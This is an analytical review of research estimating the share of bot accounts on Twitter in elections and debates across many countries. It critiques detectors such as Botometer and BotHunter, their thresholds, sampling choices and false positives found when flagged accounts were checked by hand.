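Ng and Carley write that they calculated each country's percentage by dividing its number of bots by "the total number of bots". The percentages would then add up to 100%, and no more than five countries could have 20%. They probably divided by the number of accounts in each country, as the supplement to their paper implies, but the wording is ambiguous. They also write that bots are more concentrated in politically charged countries such as China and the United States. That could be true of the number of bots, but not of their share if the share is the same everywhere.

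The country and language results are hard to reconcile even with the more sensible denominator. Going by the language results, Japan should have a bot share of about 28%, because nearly everyone who posts in Japanese lives there, and countries where almost everyone posts in English should have about 15%. One possible explanation is that the country figures cover only accounts with a recognisable place name on their profile, while the language figures cover all accounts. Simple bots often have no description, so they would be missing from the country figures. The country figure of "about 20%" may also be a loose summary of a map on which countries differ considerably.

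*An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* reports that 28.9% of the accounts discussing one Japanese controversy were bots, almost the same as Ng and Carley's 28.3% for Japan. But the two studies covered different topics and years and used different detectors, so the match may be a coincidence.

The choice of hashtags also affects both sets of figures. Nearly all of the hundreds of hashtags that Ng and Carley list are English, and most are slogans for or against vaccination, such as #VaccinesWork and #VaccinesKill. To enter the sample, someone posting in Japanese or Greek had to add an English slogan, which campaigners, news services and automated accounts may do more often than ordinary users. This may partly explain the higher shares for Japanese and Greek.

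### The same authors' comparison of seven events

Ng and Carley's other 2025 study, the source of the baseline of about 20% bots for any event, used a different detector, BotHunter, with a threshold of 0.7. The average bot share across seven events was 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Five of the events in what Ng and Carley call a global comparison are North American: the 2019 Canadian election, the 2020 American election, the protests against American lockdowns, and two Marvel films. The other two are the Covid-19 pandemic, which accounts for 209 million of the roughly 215 million users listed by event, and a combined set of elections in Indonesia, Taiwan and Singapore. Ng and Carley leave a comparison of countries to future work.

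They mainly studied how bots and people behave. Accounts they classified as bots averaged 56,779 posts and 1,268 followers, while those they classified as human averaged 10,695 posts and 4,164 followers. People replied and quoted more, while bots used more hashtags and mentions. Some of these differences may come from the detector, since a program that treats heavy posting as a sign of automation will tend to classify heavy posters as bots.

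In most of the events, bots exchanged reposts, replies and mentions with bots more often than people did, but in the Asian elections bots made up about 12% of the contacts of both groups. Ng and Carley also compared how accounts described themselves, using a list of identity words from an American survey. These words appeared in the profiles of 38.9% of the people in the Canadian debate but only 17.5% of those in the Asian debates. Asian users may describe themselves differently, but an American word list would also miss many descriptions in Indonesian or Chinese.

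BotHunter may also be less accurate than the similar averages suggest. When Ng and Carley developed Multilingual BotBuster, they tested BotHunter on the same three labelled datasets, and its F1 scores were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.37.

### Four elections in Asia

Uyheng and Carley (2021), in *Computational Analysis of Bot Activity in the Asia-Pacific*, analyzed each country's political discussion separately. They collected posts for five weeks around each of four national elections, ending a week after the vote. They searched for the official election hashtags and the names of leading candidates, and checked these terms with local participants.

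They used the simplest level of BotHunter, which relies mainly on profile information. This let them compare the language and contacts of bots and people without using the same features to classify the accounts. It may also make the results less sensitive to language. They show what happens at five different thresholds:

| Election | Posts | Accounts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
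| Indonesia 2019 | 866,000 | 204,000 | 52% | 37% | 23% | 11% | 3% |
| Philippines 2019 | 779,000 | 227,000 | 52% | 38% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Taiwan 2020 | 274,000 | 86,000 | 63% | 51% | 39% | 25% | 10% |
| Singapore 2020 | 240,000 | 42,000 | 71% | 59% | 44% | 27% | 10% |

Uyheng and Carley prefer a threshold of 0.8, which gives 11% for both Indonesia and the Philippines, 25% for Taiwan and 27% for Singapore. The order of the countries barely changes with the threshold, but Singapore's share is 1.4 times Indonesia's at 0.5 and about three times at 0.9. At 0.7, the threshold used in the comparison of seven events, Indonesia would be close to the supposed worldwide baseline and Singapore would be at twice that level.

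They attribute the difference to the size of the debates, because bots make up a larger share where fewer people take part. They add that the raw number of bots was much higher in Indonesia and the Philippines. By their own figures, however, Taiwan had almost as many bots as Indonesia, with about 21,500 and 22,000 respectively, while the Philippines had 25,000 and Singapore 11,000. These numbers vary much less than the number of participants, possibly because some spam accounts use any popular hashtag, whatever the size of the debate. In Singapore, the hashtags that bots used more than people included several about jewellery, and in Taiwan many were about Korean pop groups.

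Bots that use political hashtags are not always part of a hidden campaign. In Indonesia, bots favoured slogans for President Joko Widodo, but also the hashtags of local police stations' public relations offices. A detector may flag an official account that posts on a schedule, and that account then counts towards the 11% just as a fake supporter does.

Uyheng and Carley had no accounts from these elections already labeled as bot or human, so they compared BotHunter with Botometer on 1,000 accounts per country, spread evenly over the range of scores. The two tools agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.27. Botometer's scores dated from a year or more later, after Twitter had suspended some of the accounts, which may have weakened the agreement.

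In Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, Twitter had suspended accounts with higher BotHunter scores more often, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.77, although the weakest of these was not statistically significant. In Taiwan the correlation was slightly negative. The highest-scoring accounts posted about 50% more than the lowest-scoring ones in Taiwan, twice as much in Singapore and the Philippines, and four times as much in Indonesia.

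Uyheng and Carley see these results as signs that Taiwan's online debate was healthier and that its bots broke fewer rules. But the same results would appear if many of the flagged accounts in Taiwan belonged to people. Hashtags such as #TaiwanVotes may also have drawn many foreign observers, whose profiles a detector could flag as unusual. Until people who read Chinese check a sample of the accounts, it is hard to say whether Taiwan had twice Indonesia's share of bots.

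### The American and German elections

Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021), in *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, compared the 2016 American presidential election with the 2017 German federal election. They collected the candidates' posts and reposts of them, about 40 million in total for the United States and 570,000 for Germany. They then chose 100 "retweet events" for each country, each made up of a candidate's post and all its reposts. The reposting accounts numbered 196,375 in the American data and 15,352 in the German data.

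Boichak and colleagues sampled the two countries differently, and a difference in bot share could easily come from the sampling. For the United States, they took 25 events, both small and large, from each of four candidates, including the Green and Libertarian ones. For Germany, they took the 100 largest events, which came from five politicians. Angela Merkel had no Twitter account, so the chancellor's own supporters are missing. Boichak and colleagues do not give an exact bot share for the American accounts, but they write that the suspicious accounts were in line with earlier estimates of about a quarter of the debate.

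Their German figures are more useful because they scored the same accounts twice with Botometer, once during the campaign and once eleven months later:

| German accounts | During the campaign | Eleven months later |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as human | 13,026 (85%) | 9,704 (63%) |
| Scored as bots | 1,889 (12%) | 2,662 (17%) |
| Protected (private) | 232 (1.5%) | 1,575 (10%) |
| Deleted | 205 (1.3%) | 1,411 (9%) |

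Among the German accounts that Botometer could score, the bot share rose from 12.7% to 21.5% when the same accounts were scored again later. That change is larger than many of the differences between countries in other studies. Boichak and colleagues suggest that many real users posted less after the election, which made them look more like bots, and mention that Botometer's makers may have changed the program in the meantime. Because the American accounts were scored eight months after the vote, Boichak and colleagues used the later German scores for the comparison. That makes the timing more similar, though both countries' figures are probably too high.

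The bot estimates also include deleted and protected accounts as suspicious, because so many accounts disappeared or went private after the elections. By the later check, roughly 9% of the accounts in each country or slightly more had gone private, and 9% to 11% no longer existed. Because these rates were so similar in two very different campaigns, they could reflect normal turnover among Twitter users.

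Boichak and colleagues mainly studied influence, using regressions to test whether events with more bot-like accounts were larger and whether they brought candidates new followers. In the United States, a higher average bot score went with more new followers but fewer reposts. In Germany, neither relationship was statistically significant. Accounts that reposted the same message more than once were a better predictor of an event's size in both countries. In the most striking German case, 266 accounts produced 1,212 reposts of one message by Alice Weidel of the far-right party AfD, and about 70% of those accounts were private when checked later. An operation like that can add many reposts while hardly changing the bot share of participants.

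### Why the even 20% and BotPercent's ranking disagree

The studies by Ng and Carley and by Tan and colleagues differ at almost every step, though they seem to answer the same question about the world's countries.

| | BotPercent's ranking | Worldwide inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Followers of a president or prime minister | Accounts that posted about vaccines |
| How an account gets its country | From the leader it follows | From a place name on its profile |
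| Period | Not reported | 2021 |
| Training accounts | Mostly human | About half bots in two of three sets |
| Results for English | English-speaking countries generally above average | Lowest of the languages in the text |

Both results could be correct, since a country can have few bots among its leader's followers and many in its debates. Vaccines drew campaigners from many countries in 2021, and an operator could use the same bots everywhere. The share of bots among a leader's followers depends more on local matters, such as how long the leader has been in office and whether anyone bought followers for the account.

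The results for English suggest that the detectors are also part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues found more bots in English-speaking countries, while Ng and Carley found a lower share among accounts writing in English than among those writing in Thai, Japanese or Greek. Real differences between followers and participants could produce this reversal, but so could the way each detector classifies accounts in languages it handles poorly. BotPercent may lean towards "human" when the text provides little information, while Multilingual BotBuster, which was trained on datasets with many more bots, may lean towards "bot". Gallwitz and Kreil's objection therefore applies to this comparison too.

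The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because neither team reports its detector's error rates by country. Running both detectors on the same French, Japanese and Nigerian accounts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tools.

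## Studies of followers and election debates in single countries

Researchers who study one country can choose the hashtags, candidates and dates that matter there, and they often read the language. They also choose their own detector, threshold and group to count, so estimates of 5% in Spain and 24% in Japan may reflect similar levels of bot activity.

### Followers of German and Finnish politicians

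Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, ran Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties before and during the 2017 federal election campaign. They analysed 638,674 followers before the campaign and 838,026 during it, and counted accounts that scored above 0.76 as bots. The bot share rose from 7.1% to 9.9%.

The parties had an estimated 45,000 bot followers before the campaign and 83,000 during it. They gained roughly 199,000 followers in between, so bots made up nearly a fifth of the increase. Somebody may have bought followers for the parties, spam accounts may have followed parties that were suddenly in the news, or Botometer may have mistaken new Twitter users for bots.

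Whatever these accounts were, they did little campaigning. The percentage of active bots stayed about the same. The most popular and most active bots used few political hashtags, and almost none of those hashtags were about German politics.

The increase from 7.1% to 9.9% is more trustworthy than either percentage. If Botometer wrongly flags the same proportion of real people both times, most of the error cancels when one share is subtracted from the other. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, for example, a reported rise of 2.8 points corresponds to a true rise of about 3.6 points. This works only if new followers are as easy to classify as old ones. The percentages themselves depend heavily on how often Botometer mistakes German speakers for bots, and later hand checks suggest that it often does.

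Rossi and colleagues (2020) studied the accounts that followed leading Finnish politicians before the 2019 parliamentary election. For *Detecting Political Bots on Twitter during the 2019 Finnish Parliamentary Election*, they built a classifier from profile data instead of using Botometer. They found a very large number of bots but thought a foreign attempt to influence the election was an unlikely explanation. A classifier can't show why an account follows a politician, so that conclusion rests on evidence other than its scores.

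### Suspicious accounts in Sweden and the Netherlands

The most recent figure for followers comes from Sweden, which held a general election in September 2026. Euronews' *Thousands of suspicious accounts followed Swedish political voices, researchers say* (2026) reports more than 8,500 suspicious X accounts. The Spanish version, *Investigadores hallan 8.500 cuentas falsas extranjeras que seguían a políticos suecos* (2026), calls the accounts fake, links them to Africa and Asia, and attributes them to paid amplification services.

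Calling an account "suspicious" is a different claim from calling it "fake", and neither label shows whether software ran the account. The Swedish figure of 8,500 is a count, so it cannot be compared with the German percentages. It would be 1.7% of the politicians' audience if they had 500,000 different followers between them, and 8.5% if they had 100,000.

Before Sweden's 2018 election, the country's defence research agency counted automated accounts that discussed Swedish politics and found that their number nearly doubled between July and August. The subheading of The Independent's *Surge in fake Twitter accounts spouting anti-immigrant bile sparks fears* says that automated accounts were 40% more likely than genuine ones to support the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats, but the article says that about 40% of automated accounts favoured the party. If 20% of genuine accounts supported the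 party, the subheading would mean that 28% of automated accounts did, not 40%.

Alliance4Europe (2026), a non-profit that tracks disinformation, examined a set of accounts that concentrated on Dutch content and identified a significant number of them as anomalous. Some had Dutch names and biographies and mostly reposted Dutch messages. Others had English profiles that gave a location in the United States. Most of the active ones were either repurposed accounts of Trump supporters or parts of wider foreign networks with stated locations in several West African and Southeast Asian countries.

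Accounts with such histories are harder for detectors to catch, because an old account with an established profile looks more like a person than a new one. They also mean that a country's bot share may change from month to month with the sellers' customers. Alliance4Europe identified the accounts through a mapping exercise, which is a good way to find a network but can't be used to estimate its share of the Dutch debate.

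### Spain's 2019 election

Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020), in *Spotting political social bots in Twitter*, studied the Spanish general election of 10 November 2019. They collected 5.8 million posts from 783,185 accounts, published from 4 October to 11 November, that used any of 46 hashtags. They started with party names and campaign slogans and added hashtags as news broke, such as the government's exhumation of the dictator Francisco Franco. They scored the accounts with Botometer's "universal" score, which leaves out the features that depend on English.

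The researchers report that 5.12% of the accounts were bots, but their method practically fixed that number in advance. They classified the 5% of accounts with the highest scores as bots, the lowest 75% as people and the rest as uncertain. The same rule would give about 5% whether none or half of the accounts in a debate were bots.

The top 5% of accounts scored at least 0.691, and the top quarter scored at least 0.236. Slightly under 5% of accounts would have passed the threshold of 0.7 that some other researchers use, and between 5% and 25% would have passed 0.5. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues regard their rule as conservative and believe the real number of bots was significantly higher. If they had also counted the uncertain accounts as bots, the share would have been about 24%.

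The accounts they classified as bots made 178,502 posts, about 3% of the total. Unlike the bots in Ng and Carley's seven events, these accounts posted less than those classified as human, averaging 4.5 posts each against 7.3. Reposts made up 92% of the bot accounts' posts and 86% of the human accounts' posts. The uncertain accounts posted the most, averaging nearly nine posts each.

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues also tried to work out which parties the bots favoured. They labelled the accounts of 1,000 politicians, 200 from each of the five main parties, and trained six algorithms on how positively those accounts wrote about each party. Only about half the bots had posted something that mentioned a single party and could be classified. Of these, 38% matched one party, and the rest matched two or more or could not be placed with confidence. The bots were more hostile to rival parties than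 to their own, but this finding is partly circular, because the algorithms used that hostility to assign them to parties.

They saw signs of planning in the timing. More than 500 bots that leaned towards the far-right party Vox first appeared on the day its leader, Santiago Abascal, was a guest on a popular television show, and more than 5,000 new bots appeared in the last ten days before the vote. However, a bot "appeared" when it first used one of the tracked hashtags, which included some about the show, so many ordinary viewers must have appeared in the data that day too. The timing would point to an organised campaign only if the number of new bots rose proportionally more than the number of new human accounts.

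### Brazil from 2018 to 2023

The largest single-country collection covers Brazil's 2018 and 2022 presidential elections. For *Bots, Elections, and Controversies*, Pacheco (2023) gathered 437 million posts from 13 million accounts between 30 August 2018 and 14 March 2023 by tracking presidential candidates and, from 2022, political parties. Pacheco identified bots with BotometerLite, a simplified version of Botometer that uses only the profile information attached to each post, so it can score millions of old posts and the Portuguese text does not affect the result.

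On most days, between 15% and 20% of the accounts that posted scored above 0.5, but on a few days more than 50% did. The share peaked after the first wave of Covid-19 and after the 2022 election, in which Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated President Jair Bolsonaro. Pacheco focused on trends instead of giving a single estimate for the whole debate, because a different threshold would change the numbers but not the stable pattern.

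A daily share also can't be read as a share of the 13 million accounts. If 100 bots post every day and 900 people each post on one day in ten, bots are 10% of all the accounts but 53% of those posting on a typical day, when 100 bots and 90 people post. If the platform keeps suspending bots and their owners keep replacing them, the daily share could instead be lower than the share of all accounts.

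The average bot score of all posts rose over the years, while the daily share of suspicious accounts stayed fairly level. Pacheco concluded that the bots were participating more intensively in the debate. That is plausible, but the average would also rise if people with middling scores posted more. BotometerLite, trained in 2020, may also have become less accurate as bots and ordinary profiles changed.

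Pacheco also looked for signs of manipulation without relying on a bot detector. Some accounts had used more than 100 different handles, and groups of accounts had shared the same handle at different times. More than 20,000 accounts in the debate had been created on one day in 2022. Another 41 had a creation date of 1 January 1970, decades before Twitter existed. Pacheco left open whether this was a glitch or something malicious, but it is almost certainly a glitch, because many computer systems count time from that date and display it when the real one is missing.

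In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) studied how bots behaved in the same collection, using 315 million posts up to the end of June 2022. They ran their comparisons at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Original posts made up only 5% to 10% of the bots' output at the two lower thresholds. At 0.9, the proportion of replies among bots' posts jumped from about 25% to nearly 80% after the 2018 election, while for accounts classified as human it stayed between 20% and 40%.

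Bal and Pacheco interpret the jump in replies as a tactic for getting into other people's conversations, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. After the election, accounts had a president-elect to answer instead of a campaign to promote, and replies rose from 14% to 30% of posts across the whole debate. A tool that sees only profiles could easily give a high bot score to a new account with few followers that mostly replies to politicians. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading a sample of these replies.

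They also compared what bots and people wrote about in October 2018, the month of the vote. They trained a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find 20 topics in each set of posts. Bolsonaro's name recurred in the bots' topics, while people's topics covered more candidates, how to vote, the economy and personal reflections. But one of the bots' first five topics was the campaign of Bolsonaro's opponent, Fernando Haddad, so the bots did not all support one side. The comparison used the loosest threshold, 0.5, which probably counted many people as bots.

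The results on emotional tone depended on the threshold for classifying an account as a bot. At 0.5 and 0.7, bots' daily average tone varied less than people's, but at 0.9 it varied more. Bal and Pacheco suggest that the most obvious bots may have been deliberately provocative. A simpler explanation may be that far fewer accounts pass a threshold of 0.9, and an average over fewer posts varies more from day to day.

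Reports on the 2026 presidential election concern fake profiles made with AI. In *Cuidado*, a September article in the magazine *Veja*, Marques (2026) wrote that such profiles were being used to persuade Brazilians to vote for or against candidates. In *Manipulação política via algoritmos*, published in October, the legal columnist Frazão (2026) cited recent research by NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, as a reason for continued concern. Neither warning can be compared with the 15% to 20% from the earlier elections, which is a share of accounts. A person may also run an AI-written profile, in which case it is a fake account but not a bot. Detectors trained before 2021 learned from bots whose profiles were often empty or crude, whereas a language model can write a convincing Portuguese biography in seconds.

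### Japan in 2017, 2022 and 2023

Ordinary Botometer produced higher figures in Japan. Ippa and Hashimoto (2024), in *An Analysis of Socialbots Activities and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media*, used it with a threshold of 0.5 on two political debates, as well as on the business controversy with 28.9% bots. The first debate was about the state funeral of former prime minister Shinzo Abe, which divided the country. They collected every post they could find containing the words "state funeral" from 8 July 2022, when a gunman killed Abe, to the funeral on 27 September. The second debate was about the local elections held across Japan in April 2023.

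| Debate | Accounts | Bot share of accounts | Posts | Bot share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State funeral, 2022 | 980,714 | 17.4% | 21.3 million | 30.1% |
| Local elections, 2023 | 143,440 | 23.8% | 441,000 | 37.4% |

In both debates, accounts classified as bots posted about twice as often as the others, averaging 38 posts against 18 in the funeral debate. People also reposted them, and the bots they reposted had profile pictures and biographies nearly as often as human accounts did. Ippa and Hashimoto see this as a sign that such bots are hard to recognise, but one would also expect it if many of them were people misclassified as bots.

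There is direct evidence of such mistakes for the local elections. Of the 2,161 supposed bots that people reposted, 229 had a verified badge, and all 229 belonged to local governments, politicians or news organisations. Ippa and Hashimoto treat them as false positives. Some may have posted by software, like the official accounts in Indonesia's election debate, but few readers would expect the 23.8% of accounts reported as bots to include city offices. The 2,161 accounts are only 6% of those classified as bots in this debate, and nobody has checked the other 94%.

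Ippa and Hashimoto compare their results with a well-known estimate for the 2016 American presidential election, in which bots were about 14% of accounts and 19% of posts. They conclude that bots have more influence in Japan. The comparison cannot support this conclusion, because the American researchers used a version of Botometer from 2016, while the Japanese scores come from a version released in 2020 and trained on about four times as many bots. A bot share also measures presence and is weak evidence of influence.

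Their evidence that Botometer works in Japanese is also weak. They cite a test in which another Japanese team's language-independent model classified about 95% of accounts correctly. They consider that model equivalent to Botometer's universal score, but it is a different program.

Mintal and Vancel studied the 2017 general election. According to Ippa and Hashimoto, they examined 94,451 accounts that posted between 10 and 23 October 2017 and classified 2,411 of them (2.6%) as bots, which wrote 4.3% of the posts. A change of method could account for most of the apparent ninefold growth in the bot share in Japanese election debates in under six years, because Mintal and Vancel did not use Botometer.

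### Venezuela and Iran: rules instead of a detector

Some researchers do not use trained detectors, so they do not need labelled accounts in the local language. Twitter used to record which app had sent each post. In *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015) used this record to look for reposts made with apps designed for automatic posting, such as Botize and Masterfollow.

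One study covered six Venezuelan politicians, four from the governing party and two from the opposition, from 1 January to 31 May 2015. The six wrote 11,796 posts in that period. For the 1,721 posts (15%) that were reposted most, the researchers collected 205,077 reposts and recorded the app used to make each one. About 2% of these reposts came from bot apps.

| Politician | Side | Reposts from bot apps |
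|---|---|---|
| Leopoldo López | Opposition | 4.4% |
| Nicolás Maduro, president | Government | 2.0% |
| Luis López | Government | 1.9% |
| Diosdado Cabello | Government | 0.7% |
| Henrique Capriles | Opposition | 0.5% |
| Tareck El Aissami | Government | 0.4% |

The paper also gives a figure of almost 7% for Leopoldo López and, in its summary, an overall share of less than 10%. The actual result for the whole sample is 2%.

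Forelle and colleagues found that the radical opposition, López's party Voluntad Popular, used bots the most. Many of the accounts presented themselves as the party's local branches, including one for the small town of Bejuma. The researchers suspect that the party itself ran these as a media strategy, so the accounts may have been genuine apart from the automation. Others posed as ordinary citizens but could be identified as bots because they reposted the same messages at exactly the same time. Maduro had his own app, *Retuitear al Presidente* ("Retweet the President"). Overall, the bots mostly promoted public events and meetings with foreign leaders, and seldom attacked opponents.

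This method rarely mistakes a person for a bot, because hardly anyone installs Botize to post by hand. It misses any bot that uses a custom program or controls an ordinary web browser, so 2% is closer to a minimum. The sampling may have lowered the figure further, because Twitter supplied only the 100 most recent reposts of a post at any one time, and automatic accounts usually repost within minutes. By the time the researchers asked for the list, later reposts could have pushed the bots off it, especially for politicians as popular as Maduro and Capriles.

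Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, combined the app record with three other rules. They collected 899,745 posts containing the word "Iran" over 24 hours on 30 and 31 December 2017, as protests spread through the country. A post was suspicious if it met any of these conditions:

- It came from one of 97 apps that could automate posting (24,718 posts).
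- Its author had more than 100 followers and followed about the same number of accounts (58,372 posts).
- Its author posted more than 165 times a day, the level that marked off the most active 5% of users.
- It repeated the text of another post without being a repost (820 posts).

A post counted as a bot's if it met at least two conditions, and verified accounts were excluded. By this rule, 1.12% of posts came from bots, while 13.12% were suspicious. The two figures differ only because the first requires two conditions and the second requires one. The third condition resembles the Spanish rule because it always flags 5% of users.

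Even the stricter figure probably counts some people as bots. Of the 20 most active accounts that Thieltges and colleagues classified as bots, 12 posted through Twitter's own phone apps or website, between 207 and 476 times a day. Many had nearly as many followers as accounts they followed. A devoted activist who follows back every follower would meet both conditions. Only one of the 20 identified itself as a bot.

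The supposed bots used more negative words than other accounts, mentioned Donald Trump more often, and used his supporters' hashtag, #MAGA. The posts by people contained more Persian. The word list for measuring tone was English and could not score Persian posts properly, which may explain some of the difference in tone. A search for "Iran" in Latin letters mostly finds foreigners discussing Iran, so the 1.12% applies to a worldwide, largely English-language debate on one day. The share of bots among Iranian users could be quite different.

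### Which of these results can be compared

The table lists each result and the group its percentage refers to. All the percentages date from before Twitter became X in July 2023.

| Country | Year | Group counted | Method | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2017, before the campaign | Followers of seven parties | Botometer, above 0.76 | 7.1% |
| Germany | 2017, during the campaign | Followers of seven parties | Botometer, above 0.76 | 9.9% |
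| Spain | 2019 | Accounts in the election debate | Botometer, top 5% of scores | 5.1% |
| Brazil | 2018–2023 | Accounts posting on a given day | BotometerLite, above 0.5 | Usually 15–20% |
| Japan | 2017 | Accounts in the election debate | Another method | 2.6% |
| Japan | 2022 | Accounts in the state funeral debate | Botometer, 0.5 | 17.4% |
| Japan | 2023 | Accounts in the local election debate | Botometer, 0.5 | 23.8% |
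| Venezuela | 2015 | Reposts of six politicians | Posting app | About 2% |
| Iran | 2017 | Posts containing "Iran", worldwide | At least two of four rules | 1.1% |

The two German rows are the most comparable, because Keller and Klinger measured the same parties' followers with the same tool and threshold. The Japanese figures for 2022 and 2023 also share a tool and threshold, so the difference between them could be real. But it could also arise because a local election attracts proportionally more official accounts, which Botometer tends to flag, than a dispute over a funeral does. Neither figure can be compared with the 2017 figure.

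The results for Brazil and Japan are hard to compare, even though both use a threshold of 0.5 and the percentages are similar. Botometer uses the content of posts and BotometerLite does not, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same in both. The Brazilian figure is also daily. Spain's share at a threshold of 0.5 would lie somewhere between 5% and 25%, a range that includes the figures for both Brazil and Japan, so Spain could have had a far smaller share of bots than Japan or a slightly larger one.

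The Venezuelan and Iranian percentages are lower than most of the others, and they are shares of posts, not accounts. The two studies' rules detect only some kinds of automation, so the low figures are not evidence that either country had fewer bots than Brazil. The two figures also can't be compared with each other, because the Venezuelan one covers reposts of six politicians and the Iranian one covers a worldwide keyword search.

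The choice of tool matters as much in studies from elsewhere. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues list earlier studies of elections, riots and other events, in which the share of accounts classified as bots ranged from 0.09% to 18%. In one of those studies, a detector called DeBot classified 0.29% of accounts as bots, but those accounts had written 12% of the posts.

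## What hand-checking in the local language shows about detectors

The most direct way to test a detector on a country's accounts is to have people examine those accounts. Several teams have done this with Botometer, the tool behind many of the percentages in the previous sections, and found that most of the flagged accounts they checked belonged to people. A group at New York University instead had Russian speakers label accounts first, then built a detector from the labels.

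### Botometer on German and American accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that a human reader could hardly misclassify. The people were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 accounts, largely from a public catalogue called Botwiki and mostly posting in English, plus 27 that posted in German. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled and partly trained the tool on. A script requested a score for each account every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019 and collected 374,724 valid scores.

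They first calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Botometer offers a universal score, which is language-independent, and an English score, which also uses features that depend on English.

| Accounts compared | AUC, universal score | AUC, English score |
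|---|---|---|
| American politicians and mostly English bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accounts labelled by Botometer's makers | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| German politicians and mostly English bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The last row depends on only 27 bots, but the tool did much worse on German politicians in both comparisons. That is odd, because the universal score ignores the wording of posts, so German text can't directly explain the gap.

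Inactivity is probably part of the explanation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser hand-checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. The only automation they found was on the account of one politician who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter so that her posts appeared on both. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts and had not posted during the test.

Botometer's accuracy on American politicians may also be overstated. When Gallwitz and Kreil ran it on members of Congress in April 2018, it classified 47% of them as bots at a threshold of 0.5. In May 2019, during Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, it classified only 0.4% as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the tool's makers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. If so, some of the gap between the two countries comes from which politicians were in the training data and has little to do with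 language.

An AUC also doesn't show how many flagged accounts are people when bots are rare. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data so that 15% of accounts were bots, and applied the 0.76 threshold that Keller and Klinger had used for followers of German parties. Across all accounts, 59% of those flagged were bots, and the tool found about 20% of the bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool found about 10% of the bots.

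The German figures imply that Botometer flagged 10% of the bots and between 5% and 6% of the politicians. When the two rates are this close, no correction can produce a reliable count. The formula from the first section would turn Keller and Klinger's 7.1% into about a third of all followers and their 9.9% into nearly all of them. Politicians aren't typical followers, and Keller and Klinger used an earlier version of the tool, so neither result is a serious estimate.

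Even the 15% figure favors the tool, because Varol and colleagues estimated it with an earlier version of Botometer. If 5% of accounts were bots, only about 9% of the accounts flagged in the German test would be bots.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the mostly English bots and 22% of the German ones were above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same happened to 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the American ones. A researcher who scores a party's followers one week may therefore not get the same result a month later.

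Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might use some automation, which is why Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 accounts by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the new version of Botometer released in 2020 performs better overall, but they still consider its training data inadequate for languages other than English. They recommend that researchers who use any such tool label a substantial sample of the accounts they study by hand and publish how closely the tool and the human coders agree.

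### Three methods on the same debates

Different detectors can give different results for the same accounts, which can make it hard to get around one tool's faults by using several. In a comparison published in 2021, a team ran three methods on the same 122,884 accounts, which had posted 263,821 times in political debates in five Western democracies. The methods were Botometer, Tweetbotornot (a program for the statistical language R), and a simple rule for "heavy automation", which looks for accounts that post unusually often. All three found bots in every debate, but their results differed widely.

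The heavy-automation rule and Botometer were unlikely to flag the same accounts, because the rule picks out the accounts that post most, while Botometer often gives high scores to accounts that hardly post, as it did with German politicians. Counting only the accounts that both methods flag might be safer, but it would miss any bot that posts at a normal rate.

The team doubted that either combining methods or checking accounts by hand would solve the problem. Someone who reads an account's posts still has to infer whether software wrote or sent them. That concern is reasonable for borderline accounts, but it matters much less when a detector flags a paediatrician who posts under her own name.

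### Flagged accounts inspected one by one

Gallwitz and Kreil asked several research teams for lists of the accounts they had counted as bots, and most were very reluctant to share them. Keller and Klinger could not give them one credible example. So in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's German study. They downloaded the followers of the same seven parties, kept the 521,991 that had posted at least once, and applied the same threshold of 0.76.

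Botometer classified 270,572 of the accounts as bots, or 51.8%, five times the share that Keller and Klinger had found 20 months earlier. The most likely reason is that the tool had changed, since results from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109. They read each account's posts and exchanges with other users, and checked the timing of its posts and the apps used to send them. They concluded that none of the 109 was a bot.

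More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single post received almost the highest possible score. Others on the list had not posted for months or years. The list also included the local branch of the conservative CDU party in Villingen-Schwenningen, perhaps because it often used the buttons on Facebook and Instagram that share a post to Twitter. Six people had posted at least once from a phone game that rewards players for advertising it, such as 8 Ball Pool.

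From this, Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that the parties had no social bots among their followers. Their sample isn't quite large enough to show that. With no bots among 109 accounts, the true proportion could still be just under 3%, or about 7,400 of the flagged accounts. The 2019 list may also have overlapped little with the accounts that Keller and Klinger's version flagged in 2017, some of which Twitter may have deleted by then.

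Accounts that rarely post are also hard to classify by hand, because a purchased follower may post once and never again, and so may a genuine user who loses interest. One of the 109 had used her only post to ask Microsoft for help with her account, so she was almost certainly real. Many others would have given a reader much less information. Gallwitz and Kreil's inspection is therefore better evidence about bots that post than about fake followers.

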